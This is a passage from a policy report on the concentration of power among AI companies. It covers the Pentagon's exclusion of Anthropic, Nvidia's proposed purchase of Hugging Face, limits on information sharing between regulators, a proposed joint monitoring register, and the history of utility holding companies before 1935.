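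The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

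### How quickly agencies could replace Claude

The ban was an unplanned test of how much each agency depended on one model.

| Agency or system | What happened | Time since 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | Same day |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models | About a week |
| Pentagon's classified systems | Moved about 90 per cent of the work | More than six months |
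| Pentagon as a whole | Stopped using Anthropic's products | About seven months |

The civilian agencies turned Claude off quickly, but this does not show that they could replace it without loss, though some probably had little to replace. GSA could remove Claude from its shared platform, USAi, and leave other companies' models in place. The SEC also cut off access to Claude quickly, so there is little reason to think it needed Claude badly enough to review Anthropic's prospectus leniently.

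The Pentagon had a harder task because Claude was part of other systems. One was Maven, a platform built by the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps select targets. McNamee reported in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, citing the Washington Post, that the military kept using Claude through Maven in its campaign in Iran after the ban, while it waited for a replacement. Hegseth's department still depended on Claude that week, even though he had called Anthropic's position a betrayal.

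Michael said in September that the Maven work had moved "months ago". He also admitted that, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had planned to finish the move by the end of August. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, and that this had taken longer than planned because Claude was built into several systems (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

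Seven months is shorter than the 18 months Anthropic's clearance took, mainly because other leading developers were already working with the Pentagon. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on 31 August on GenAI.mil, the military's AI portal for unclassified work. A department whose only supplier had no close rivals would have waited longer.

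It is unclear whether the replacements work as well as Claude. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to present the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. That official blamed GenAI.mil's restrictions, which prevented users from building agents or connecting the models to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

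The government also remained interested in Anthropic after the ban. In April 2026 the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, and press reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Lin treated this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. It also suggests that they wanted the model too much to give it up, which is the clearest sign in this case of a government softening its treatment of a company whose product it needed.

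### The government's buying power

Anthropic could easily afford to lose its Pentagon contract. Spread over two years, the contract's $200 million maximum comes to $100 million a year, about 0.15 per cent of the company's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The wider ban was a much greater threat. An Anthropic executive estimated that it could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it.

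Hegseth's announcement could have done even more damage through Anthropic's suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, so his ban on "any commercial activity", taken literally, would have stopped them from renting Anthropic the computing power it needs to run Claude. Lin found that he had no legal authority for this secondary boycott and blocked it in her March order. The appeals court did not reinstate it. Anthropic completed its record share sale in November, but a court order had protected it from the harshest measures for most of the intervening time.

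A developer with weaker finances might have given in before a court could help. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the label. Seventeen former officials from both parties made a similar argument for a rehearing, saying the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

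Buying from several suppliers, the usual remedy for lock-in, protects an agency from a supplier that refuses to cooperate, but it also makes each supplier easier to punish. If three companies can do the same work, the government can drop any that objects, and the other two will see that objecting can lose them business. This leverage is desirable when a company is trying to escape the law, but less so when it is refusing to help with something the public would also oppose, such as mass surveillance. Procurement records should therefore show both how quickly an agency could leave a supplier and what the agency demanded from it.

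In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), former regulators Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer argue that a handful of companies now make decisions with little outside review. They want Congress to create an expert federal agency for AI. Such an agency would probably need advanced models to test other advanced models, so it would have to find a way to avoid depending on the companies it oversees. Brookings faces a similar problem because, as it discloses, its donors include Google, Amazon and Meta. It says that donations do not influence its authors' findings.

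### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies can also influence their overseers by helping to choose them. A company can do this just as well when it has no government contracts and no agency uses its products.

Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta committed about $65 million to state elections, according to press reports. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

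The early results were mixed. In the Illinois Democratic primaries in March, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly won her primary with help from a committee tied to Public First Action. Many other issues affected these races, so a win is weak evidence that the spending worked. Politicians may also avoid AI regulation for fear of attracting a well-funded opponent, even if no money is ever spent against them.

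Political donations and government contracts may affect each other. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a committee that supports Trump, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. The timing fits his claim but does not prove it, since OpenAI was an obvious replacement regardless of the donation. Lin based her ruling on Anthropic's public criticism, not on donations.

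The General Services Administration and the Pentagon hold the contracts, while political action committees must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Non-profit groups such as Public First Action generally don't have to name their donors. Anthropic's $20 million donation to the group became public because the company announced it.

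## Why separate overseers can each miss the whole

Many officials already watch AI companies. Competition authorities review their mergers, securities regulators read their prospectuses, and utilities meter their electricity. Supporters of joint monitoring, in which one body combines records from several institutions, argue that all these officials can do their jobs well and still miss a dangerous concentration of power. Their argument has five premises:

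1. The power that matters comes from several holdings in combination, such as chips, contracts and votes.
2. Different bodies keep the records of those holdings.
3. A combination can be dangerous even if each part passes its own review.
4. The bodies do not join their records, or the law forbids them to.
5. Joining the records would reveal the problem early enough for someone to act.

If any of these is false, joint monitoring would be either unnecessary or useless.

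### Two companies with the same market share

Suppose two companies each sell 40 per cent of the AI that hospitals use to read scans, and a hospital needs a year to change supplier. At Company A, every share carries one vote and shareholders elect the whole board each year. At Company B, the founder has 60 per cent of the votes. The head of each company refuses to serve hospitals in any state whose governor has criticised him.

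The refusal loses money, so Company A's shareholders have a reason to elect directors who will dismiss him. Company B's shareholders have the same reason but can't elect such directors. A competition authority that measured market shares would see no difference between the companies, since each adds 1,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A securities regulator would see the founder's votes but would have no reason to ask how long a hospital takes to switch.

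Shareholders protect the hospitals here only because the decision hurts profits. If the head of Company A doubled prices instead, they might reward him.

To see why the combination matters, suppose customers would force a company to reverse a harmful decision half the time, and shareholders, acting independently, would do so 60 per cent of the time.

| Situation | Chance that the decision stands |
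|---|---|
| Customers and shareholders can both act | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent |
| A founder takes voting control | 0.5 × 1.0 = 50 per cent |
| Long contracts cut the customers' chance to 10 per cent | 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent |
| Both changes happen | 0.9 × 1.0 = 90 per cent |

Voting control alone adds 30 percentage points and long contracts alone add 16, but together they add 70, which is 24 more than the sum of their separate effects. An official who reviewed the contracts and assumed that shareholders could still step in would badly underestimate the danger.

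This result depends on customers and shareholders acting independently. If shareholders reacted only when customers left, long contracts would disable both checks at once, and a competition authority could find most of the problem alone. Joint monitoring would also add little where power comes from a single holding. An overseer needs only one record to see that ASML makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines, or that Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes.

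### What each body can see

| Body | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Competition authorities | Large mergers; contracts and internal documents of companies they investigate | Smaller deals; contracts outside an investigation |
| Securities regulators | Owners, votes, debts and major contracts of listed companies | Most of the same facts about private companies |
| Grid and utility regulators | Requests for power, service contracts and metered use | Who rents the chips, and for what |
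| Local permitting offices | Land, buildings, noise and sometimes water | Projects in the next county; often the company behind a code name |
| Procurement agencies | Prices and terms of the government's own contracts | Models inside resellers' products; what the seller owes its suppliers |
| Financial supervisors | Lending by the banks and insurers they supervise | Much lending by investment funds; the computing contracts behind the loans |

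The records are less scattered for a company that has just gone public. Anthropic's prospectus covered its voting rules, minimum payments and suppliers' loans in one document, but left out at least one large supplier. A private developer such as OpenAI publishes nothing comparable. No prospectus shows how much electricity a company's landlords have requested in one county, or which government departments could not work without its models.

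Unlike the other bodies in the table, local permitting offices let ordinary residents turn up and object. Schneier and Sanders support such objections, but worry that the fights obscure the larger power of AI companies. They suspect this suits the companies, which can absorb the loss of many individual proposals. American companies are spending about $750 billion on data centres in 2026. The market for business software is about twice that size, and Schneier and Sanders think AI companies also want to take over much of the work of lawyers, teachers and doctors.

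They are right that a county board can't do anything about this. Their claim about public attention is harder to accept, because they offer no evidence that people who oppose a data centre would otherwise campaign against corporate power. A local fight may just as well lead people to ask who owns the building and who will use it. The dispute over Google's water use in The Dalles put figures on the public record that only the city and the company had been able to see.

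Schneier and Sanders want governments to tax AI computation and build publicly controlled alternatives. A tax office could not collect this tax using electricity records alone, because they do not show whether the power was used for AI or which tenant used it. Schneier and Sanders also think demand for data centres may fall as people run smaller models on phones and personal computers. If that happened, anyone who watched only data centres would miss the power of the companies that control the phones.

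### Nvidia buys Hugging Face

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, for $12.93 billion. The site hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders, and up to $1 billion would go toward keeping staff.

*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) notes that Hugging Face's annual revenue is only $150 million, so Nvidia will pay Hugging Face's shareholders about 80 times a year's sales. Buyers often pay high prices for companies they expect to grow. But Nvidia would also gain a position between developers and the chips they choose, and Hugging Face's sales do not measure the value of that position.

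Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would barely change its share of the chip market, because the two companies mostly sell different things. The concern is that Nvidia could use Hugging Face's tools to favor its own chips, which provide most AI computing power and are the only ones that run its programming platform, CUDA. If the tools worked best on Nvidia's chips, or supported rival chips a few weeks late, many developers would choose Nvidia even though rival chips were still available.

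Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could increase competition among models. Nvidia presents Hugging Face as an open alternative to closed systems such as OpenAI's, and says the deal will give Hugging Face more resources. An authority that looked only at models might therefore welcome the deal. Ten civil society organisations urged European authorities to investigate because they believe it could make Europe more dependent on particular chips, even while reducing its dependence on particular models.

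The US Justice Department is asking about Nvidia's wider business as well as its acquisition of Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) summarises a Reuters report, based on two unnamed people, that officials are asking about Nvidia's investments and sales practices, and whether it pressured customers. They have examined its purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, which make software that distributes work among chips, and its 2025 deal to license technology and hire staff from the chip company Groq. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) describes a years-long investigation of a company with interests in several parts of the industry.

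One authority is already looking at several holdings together, which is evidence that specialists don't always examine deals in isolation. By 29 October the department had not publicly issued a second request, the demand for documents that starts an in-depth merger review.

Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep working with other companies' clouds and chips. Checking that promise would require years of repeated technical tests of how well the site supports rival chips. If Nvidia broke the promise, the consequences would depend on whether an authority had made it binding.

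### The European court case over Run:ai

The United States requires companies to report most mergers worth more than roughly $130 million, so its regulators were bound to learn of a $13 billion purchase. The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have annual sales above €250 million in the EU, and Hugging Face's worldwide sales are below that.

The Commission faced the same problem in 2024, when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli start-up. The deal fell below the EU and Italian thresholds. Italy's competition authority used its power to call in smaller deals that may threaten competition, then asked the Commission to take over under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. The Commission agreed in October and approved the purchase without conditions in December.

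Nvidia sued even though the Commission had approved the deal. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025), Nvidia argues that the Commission misread Article 22 when it agreed to review a deal below every threshold, and that Italy made its request too late. Nvidia would gain little from cancelling the review, so it presumably wants to prevent similar reviews in future.

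The dispute follows the Court of Justice's *Illumina* judgment of September 2024, which stopped the Commission from accepting deals referred by countries that had no power to review them. Seven national authorities then withdrew their requests for the Commission to review Microsoft's 2024 deal with the developer Inflection AI, according to the law firm Weil's *Catch me if you can*. The judgment did not settle whether a discretionary call-in power, which eight countries had in early 2025, counts as power to review a deal.

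The EU's General Court heard the case in March 2026, as MLex's *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week* (2026) reported. As of early December, its ruling was due later that month. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027, so the ruling could decide whether the Commission has a way to review that purchase.

If Nvidia wins, national authorities could still use their own powers, and could challenge a purchase afterwards if it amounted to an abuse of a dominant position. A Commission win may make reviews less predictable for companies. A commentator quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia/Run:ai acquisition* warned that companies might report deals to several authorities as a precaution, at a cost to everyone.

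The Run:ai approval is also a little reassuring, because officials examined the deal and found no reason to stop it. But they did so before Nvidia made its deals with SchedMD, Groq and Hugging Face. An authority that clears each purchase separately can miss their combined effect, just as an engineer who compares five data centres with today's grid one at a time can miss their combined load.

### How far existing competition law reaches

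Critics of joint monitoring can reply that competition law already deals with combinations. Godoy reported for Reuters that Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, considered how the layers of the AI stack "interrelate" a legitimate subject for investigation. European courts have recently gone further. *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* (Schrepel, 2026) analyses a September ruling on the travel company Booking's plan to buy the flight agency eTraveli.

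The General Court upheld the Commission's veto of Booking's purchase of eTraveli, which sold flights. Booking already had 60 to 70 per cent of the European market for hotel bookings through online travel agencies. The court accepted that adding even "a few tenths of a per cent" of market share could be harmful if it helped to keep a weak market as it was. Schrepel thinks few cases will meet the court's conditions, and Booking can still appeal. But the ruling lets an authority judge a small purchase by what the buyer already owns, which is close to what critics of the Hugging Face deal want.

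Competition law is probably enough to deal with many combinations of chips, software and platforms, provided an authority has jurisdiction. It does much less about Company B. Authorities can act against harmful mergers, agreements that restrict competition and abuses of dominance, but these categories don't cover a founder's extra votes, a ministry's reliance on one model, or five data centres around the same substation.

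### Whether new rivals keep power in check

Power matters less if customers will soon have alternatives. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now". Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that he cited at least five leading developers, whose models overtake one another almost weekly. Schneier and Sanders, who are far more worried about AI companies, also observe that Chinese developers are making advanced models cheaper to run. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own equipment.

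A strong objection to treating a large share of the chatbot market as lasting power is that customers may be able to switch. A hospital whose supplier mistreats it, for example, may be able to use a free model that matches what it bought last year. The objection is weaker for customers who need the newest models, since fewer companies can afford to train them. It is weaker still for computing power, because a customer who switches between leading developers may still depend on Google's.

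Many people also get open-weight models from Hugging Face. Nvidia couldn't take the models away, because users can copy the files to another site. But that site would need to attract the same community, and until it did, Nvidia would control the most convenient way to get the models that are supposed to keep the market open.

New competitors could still erode all these positions within a few years. A monitor could test this by recording how long customers take to switch suppliers. If it only counted developers, it would be assuming that customers can switch quickly.

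### What officials may not tell one another

American officials divide responsibility for AI even within competition policy. The FTC and the Justice Department agreed in 2024 that the department would lead on Nvidia and the FTC on Microsoft and OpenAI. Bologa reports that the FTC is also investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs and has begun competing with its customers. The two agencies can share files with each other fairly easily, but the law makes it harder for them to share with most other bodies.

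Merger filings have the strictest protection. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 forbids officials to make them public except in a legal or administrative proceeding, although Congress can obtain them. In 1985 two federal appeals courts ruled that the FTC could not share the filings with state attorneys general without the companies' consent, even when a state was investigating the same merger.

The FTC can also order companies to file special reports even when it suspects no wrongdoing, which is how its staff obtained the cloud partnerships' contracts. It may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information from these reports, but it may share this material with law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement. A state attorney general could qualify, but a county planning office deciding on a building permit probably could not.

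Under a third law, the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority can lose their job and spend up to a year in prison. Failing to share useful information with another agency carries no prison sentence, so an official who is unsure of the law has good reason to keep quiet.

The public has also found it harder to obtain business records since 2019, when the Supreme Court ruled on a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on how much shops earned from food stamps. The court held that an agency can withhold information that a company customarily keeps private, at least if the government promised to protect it. The agency no longer has to show that disclosure would seriously harm the company's competitive position.

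Under European rules, the Commission may use what it learns in a merger review only for that review. If its staff learned that a developer planned to triple its electricity demand in Ireland, they could not simply pass this on to the Irish grid operator.

These confidentiality rules have good reasons behind them. Companies answer more fully when they trust officials to keep their answers private, and a leaked file of every cloud provider's prices would help the providers raise prices together. Companies sometimes waive the protection. Merging companies often let American and European officials discuss their deal because this can speed up approval, but they would have no such reason to let merger officials talk to an energy regulator.

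The law is also only part of the reason overseers don't combine their records. Cape Fear Advisors, a private firm, traced Anthropic's ties to its suppliers and investors from public filings alone. Any agency could have done the same, but none has that job.

### Whether a warning would come in time

The weakest part of the argument for joint monitoring is the assumption that somebody could use the results in time. French competition officials raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, according to press reports. The investigation was almost complete in July 2026, according to *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026). The amount of new AI computing capacity was doubling about every nine months, so the industry was adding it about 14 times as fast at the end of those 34 months as at the beginning.

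The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. Almost five years later, a judge ordered the company to share some search data with competitors, including AI companies.

Authorities spend much of this time proving a case, so better records would shorten only part of the work. Suppose investigators need 6 months to collect documents and 30 months to establish and defend their conclusions. A joint register that reduced document collection to 1 month would cut the total from 36 months to 31.

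Merger reviews are quicker because companies must usually wait for permission. On Nvidia's own schedule, it will have waited at least four months before it can complete its purchase of Hugging Face, and officials can ask a court to block the deal before the businesses merge. Contracts for computing power have no waiting period. The public learned of Anthropic's minimum payments to its cloud providers only after the company had signed, too late for a monitor relying on public filings to influence the terms.

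Even a timely warning is useful only if its recipient has the power to act. Ireland's energy regulator had that power, but the American grid operator PJM mostly lacked it. Joint monitoring is therefore most promising for decisions that still need official approval, such as mergers, grid connections and government contracts. A founder's voting control usually needs no such approval, so monitors might describe the problem accurately without anyone having the authority to fix it.

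### The request to slow down together

One possible benefit of concentration is that a few developers could agree on safety more easily than many. Suppose a pause in development fails if any developer breaks it, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping its word. The pause then has a 0.9³ = 73 per cent chance of holding among three developers, but only a 0.9¹⁰ = 35 per cent chance among ten. An agreement to raise prices is also easier to keep among fewer firms, which is why competition authorities are suspicious of agreements between rivals.

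In 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, which would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term implies that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had won a narrower exemption in a draft of the annual defence bill earlier that year.

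AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes an antitrust suit, reported in September, in which customers allege that the four companies coordinated a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers.

Opinion on the exemption is divided. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) describes the request as "a ruse" but also proposes a way to organise safety talks. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's competition chief argued that competition itself reduces the risks of AI, while an American official wanted to hear more before judging any collaboration. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation, which would make an exemption unnecessary.

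The companies could want both safety and protection from competition. A developer that slows down alone must keep paying for the computing power it has reserved, and may lose customers to faster rivals. If all developers slow down, each must still pay, but its customers have fewer places to go. It is reasonable to suspect the companies of "moat-digging," but that suspicion does not settle whether a slowdown would make AI safer.

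Anyone with this suspicion also has to explain why newcomers would not overtake the companies that had slowed down. A member of the agreement might control something newcomers need. Google, for example, develops models and rents computing power to other developers. Or the government might impose the same limits on everyone, which would preserve the companies' current ranking.

Officials could judge an agreement partly by its terms. One that limited only the most dangerous training, left companies free to cut prices and expired on a fixed date would look more like a safety measure than one that divided up customers. Officials would also have to check that companies kept to the agreement. Electricity records alone would not be enough, because a developer can use the same chips to train models or to serve customers. Officials would need to compare those records with computing contracts, training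 records and prices. If having fewer developers does make safety agreements easier, someone must be able to tell whether the developers are honouring those agreements or exploiting them.

### A monitor with too much power

A body that held records of every developer's contracts, electricity use and ownership would itself concentrate power, because officials who knew all of a company's suppliers and lenders would know which ones to threaten. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's attempted boycott of Anthropic, taken literally, would have extended to its cloud providers.

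Companies could also try to influence the monitor. Today, a company that wins over one agency still faces the others, and separate overseers, though they miss things, rarely all make the same mistake for the same reason. If those agencies came to rely on a single monitor's conclusions, lobbyists and hackers could concentrate on one office.

This objection is strongest against a permanent central database controlled by people who can also punish companies. It is weaker against a body that can ask other agencies specific questions but must publish its reasons for asking and leave any penalties to those agencies. Such a body would be harder to abuse, but it would depend on the agencies to answer its questions and act on its findings.

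## How records from different institutions could be combined

One data centre can appear as a code name in a county's planning file, a newly created company in a utility's records and part of a much larger total in a prospectus. Before anyone can combine these records, someone must establish that they describe the same building. A monitor could then record who owns the building, supplies it, lends against it and controls it. It would convert the amounts in the records into common units and compare them with thresholds for closer review. Each threshold needs an institution that must respond when a company crosses it.

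### Matching names and recording ties

Banks already solve part of the naming problem with the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that stays the same when a company changes its name. The public database of these codes also lists the parent companies of many firms. A utility could ask for the code from every customer that requests more than, say, 20 megawatts, and a county could ask for it with each planning application.

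The database counts one company as another's parent only if the parent's consolidated accounts include the other company. AI XPV Platform, which owns the chips that Anthropic leases, might therefore have no listed link to Anthropic. Officials would also have to ask who will use a building and who can take it over after a missed payment. American company registries would not help much, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from a new duty to report their real owners.

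Each tie between two companies would have its own line in the monitor's record, listing its type, amount, start and end dates, notice period, source and the date it was last checked. A cloud provider that invests in a developer, lends it money and rents it computing power would have three lines, because each tie could end while the others continued. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues complain that policymakers regulate AI through separate fields, such as competition and data protection, "without a shared account of causal dependencies". A list of ties would show which companies depend on one another, though it would not explain how AI affects society.

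### Common units, thresholds and duties to respond

Payments are easiest to compare as dollars per year, because $60 billion over three years is a much larger annual payment than $60 billion over ten. Analysts can convert computing power to H100-equivalents and electricity to megawatts, as long as they label each megawatt figure as power requested, contracted or used.

Converting between units can also expose errors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts the total power draw of an AI data centre at roughly twice that of its chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, and the whole site needs about 140. If a developer reported renting that many chips at a site with a 50-megawatt grid connection, a record would be wrong, the site would have its own generators, or many of the chips would be idle.

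Crossing a threshold should start an inquiry but not count as proof of harm. Nobody has good evidence for choosing 40 per cent over 50 as the point at which a developer relies too much on one supplier. A monitor could begin with rough figures, publish them and change them as it learned which ones had picked out real problems.

Within a fixed time, the responsible institution would have to act, explain why it will not, or state that it lacks the power to act. Lawmakers could use this last answer to find gaps in the law.

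### What governments can already demand

| Tool | What it compels | How often | Who may see the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC orders under section 6(b) | Answers about a company's business, management and ties to others | Once or every year, as the FTC decides | The FTC, and law enforcers who promise confidentiality; the public sees no trade secrets |
| Securities filings | Listed companies' finances, risks, major contracts and large voting shareholders | Every year, with updates in between | Everyone, apart from terms the company may black out |
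| Ban on shared directors | No report | Never | Nobody, unless officials investigate |
| EU oversight of suppliers to finance | Financial companies' lists of their technology contracts | Every year | Financial supervisors |
| UK oversight of suppliers to finance | Self-assessments, tests and incident reports from suppliers the Treasury selects | Every year, and after incidents | The Bank of England and the financial regulators |
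| Financial Stability Board indicators | Nothing | When national authorities choose | National authorities; the public sees summaries |
| EU data centre reporting | Energy, water and capacity figures for data centres of at least 500 kilowatts | Every year | The Commission and national governments; the public sees totals |

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is the broadest of these tools. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lets the FTC demand annual or special reports, under oath if it wishes, on a company's organisation, conduct, management and relations with other companies. One order could therefore ask a developer about its suppliers, minimum payments, voting rules and requests for electricity. Because the company would answer, no agency would have to hand over a confidential file. The power does not cover banks, and the FTC can study insurers only if a congressional committee asks,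 but it can ask a developer to name its lenders.

In practice the FTC mostly uses section 6(b) for one-off studies. Its study of cloud partnerships took a year from the first orders to the report. It began an earlier study, of Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, in February 2020 and published it in September 2021. The FTC found that over about a decade these companies had completed 616 acquisitions that they did not have to report before closing.

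In October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to explain how they set personalised prices and pay. It may have stopped at nine because a federal agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies. Nine orders would cover the five largest owners of AI chips plus Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, but not the smaller cloud companies, utilities and lenders around them.

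In the 1970s the FTC required several hundred large manufacturers to report their results annually for each line of business. Many sued, but the courts upheld the programme. In 1980 Congress barred the FTC from sharing line-of-business data that would identify a company, even with other federal agencies. An annual survey of AI companies could meet the same resistance.

The FTC can also issue subpoenas when it investigates particular conduct. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over harm to consumers. Such an investigation can lead to a penalty, but it comes after the suspected harm and need not cover who finances or supplies the company.

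Securities rules do not fully cover cloud providers' stakes in AI developers. An investor that acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares must report it, but the rule excludes non-voting shares, the kind Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. Companies must also disclose when one customer provides at least a tenth of their revenue, but accounting rules do not require them to name the customer.

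Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American competition law of 1914, bans one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. It applies when each company has more than roughly $50 million in capital, with exceptions for companies that compete for only a small amount of business. The section does not mention board observers, such as the one Microsoft had at OpenAI. It also does not apply when one company only supplies the other, but Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. Nobody has to report a shared director in advance, so a monitor would have to compare lists of directors itself, which would take little work.

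The European Union's rules for finance come closest to joint monitoring. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and investment firms list their technology contracts, say how hard each important supplier would be to replace and name key subcontractors. European supervisors combine the lists to find suppliers that the whole sector depends on. In November 2025 they designated 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

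Supervisors can inspect these suppliers and fine them for refusing to cooperate, but they can only recommend that a supplier change its practices. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the supplier, which may hurt the banks more than the supplier. The reporting method would still work well outside finance. Customers report the contracts, so a supplier cannot hide a dependence by omitting it from its own accounts. Hospitals and ministries could keep similar lists of the AI models they use.

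Britain has comparable rules, in force since January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, proposed indicators for AI supplier concentration in October 2025. They cover how essential a service is, how few suppliers provide it and how easily a customer could replace it. The board cannot force anyone to collect the data, but national authorities could compare their results if they used the same indicators.

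The EU's energy reporting covers data centres as small as 500 kilowatts, far smaller than most American rules cover and about a thousandth the power of the largest sites. The Commission publishes national totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential, and even those would not show which developer rents the chips.

### Utility holding companies before 1935

In the 1920s, American states regulated the price of electricity, but many local utilities belonged to holding companies in other states. The economists James Bonbright and Gardiner Means estimated that the 40 largest holding companies controlled 89 per cent of the country's power output in 1931. Congressional investigators found that some utilities had more than ten layers of owners.

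Layers let a small investment control a large company. If each company in a chain owns 51 per cent of the one below it, the top company's share of the equity k layers down is:

0.51ᵏ

After five layers this is about 3.5 per cent, yet the top company can outvote everyone else at every level.

Holding companies could also profit by selling services to the utilities they controlled. Time reported an FTC accountant's testimony that Electric Bond & Share, one of the largest, received $9.4 million in 1927 for supervision, engineering, construction and financing, 105.4 per cent more than these services cost it. Utilities could generally recover their costs from customers, so an inflated fee could raise household bills. A state commission could see the fee in the local utility's accounts but had no authority over the company that charged it.

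The Senate asked the FTC to investigate in 1928. According to the FTC's own history, several progressive senators had wanted to hold the hearings themselves and doubted that the agency could do the job. Electric Bond & Share refused to hand over its ledgers. Knox (1929), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Smith*, ruled that the FTC could make the company's employees testify but could not demand its books on suspicion alone. The two sides were still in court in 1932. The FTC's legal position is stronger today because the Supreme Court upheld its power to demand special reports in 1950.

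FTC staff eventually examined 29 holding companies, 70 intermediate ones and 278 operating companies, and filled 94 printed volumes, according to the *Annual Report of the Federal Trade Commission* for 1936. The three groups reported assets of $6.1 billion, $5.7 billion and $7.2 billion. Adding these to get $19.0 billion would count some power stations several times, because a holding company's assets were largely shares in the companies below it. A monitor that added up AI companies' assets would face the same problem wherever one company owned part of another.

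Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932, four years into the inquiry. The collapse wiped out the holdings of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders, according to *From Insull to Enron* (2005). The FTC finished its map too late to protect them, but Congress could still use it to write new laws.

The U.S. *Public Utility Act of 1935* cited the FTC's findings and declared that holding companies' activities were "not susceptible of effective control by any State". It listed control through a "disproportionately small investment" among the abuses. Any company with 10 per cent of a utility's votes counted as a holding company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could also classify anyone with a "controlling influence" as a holding company, even if they had fewer votes or none.

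Holding companies had to register with the SEC, simplify their ownership and, in most cases, keep only one connected regional system. Huitt explains in *Natural Gas Regulation Under the Holding Company Act* that the break-up was mainly meant to shrink the companies until states could regulate them effectively. Congress combined better information with changes to the industry that made it easier to regulate.

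### What the break-up cost and why Congress repealed it

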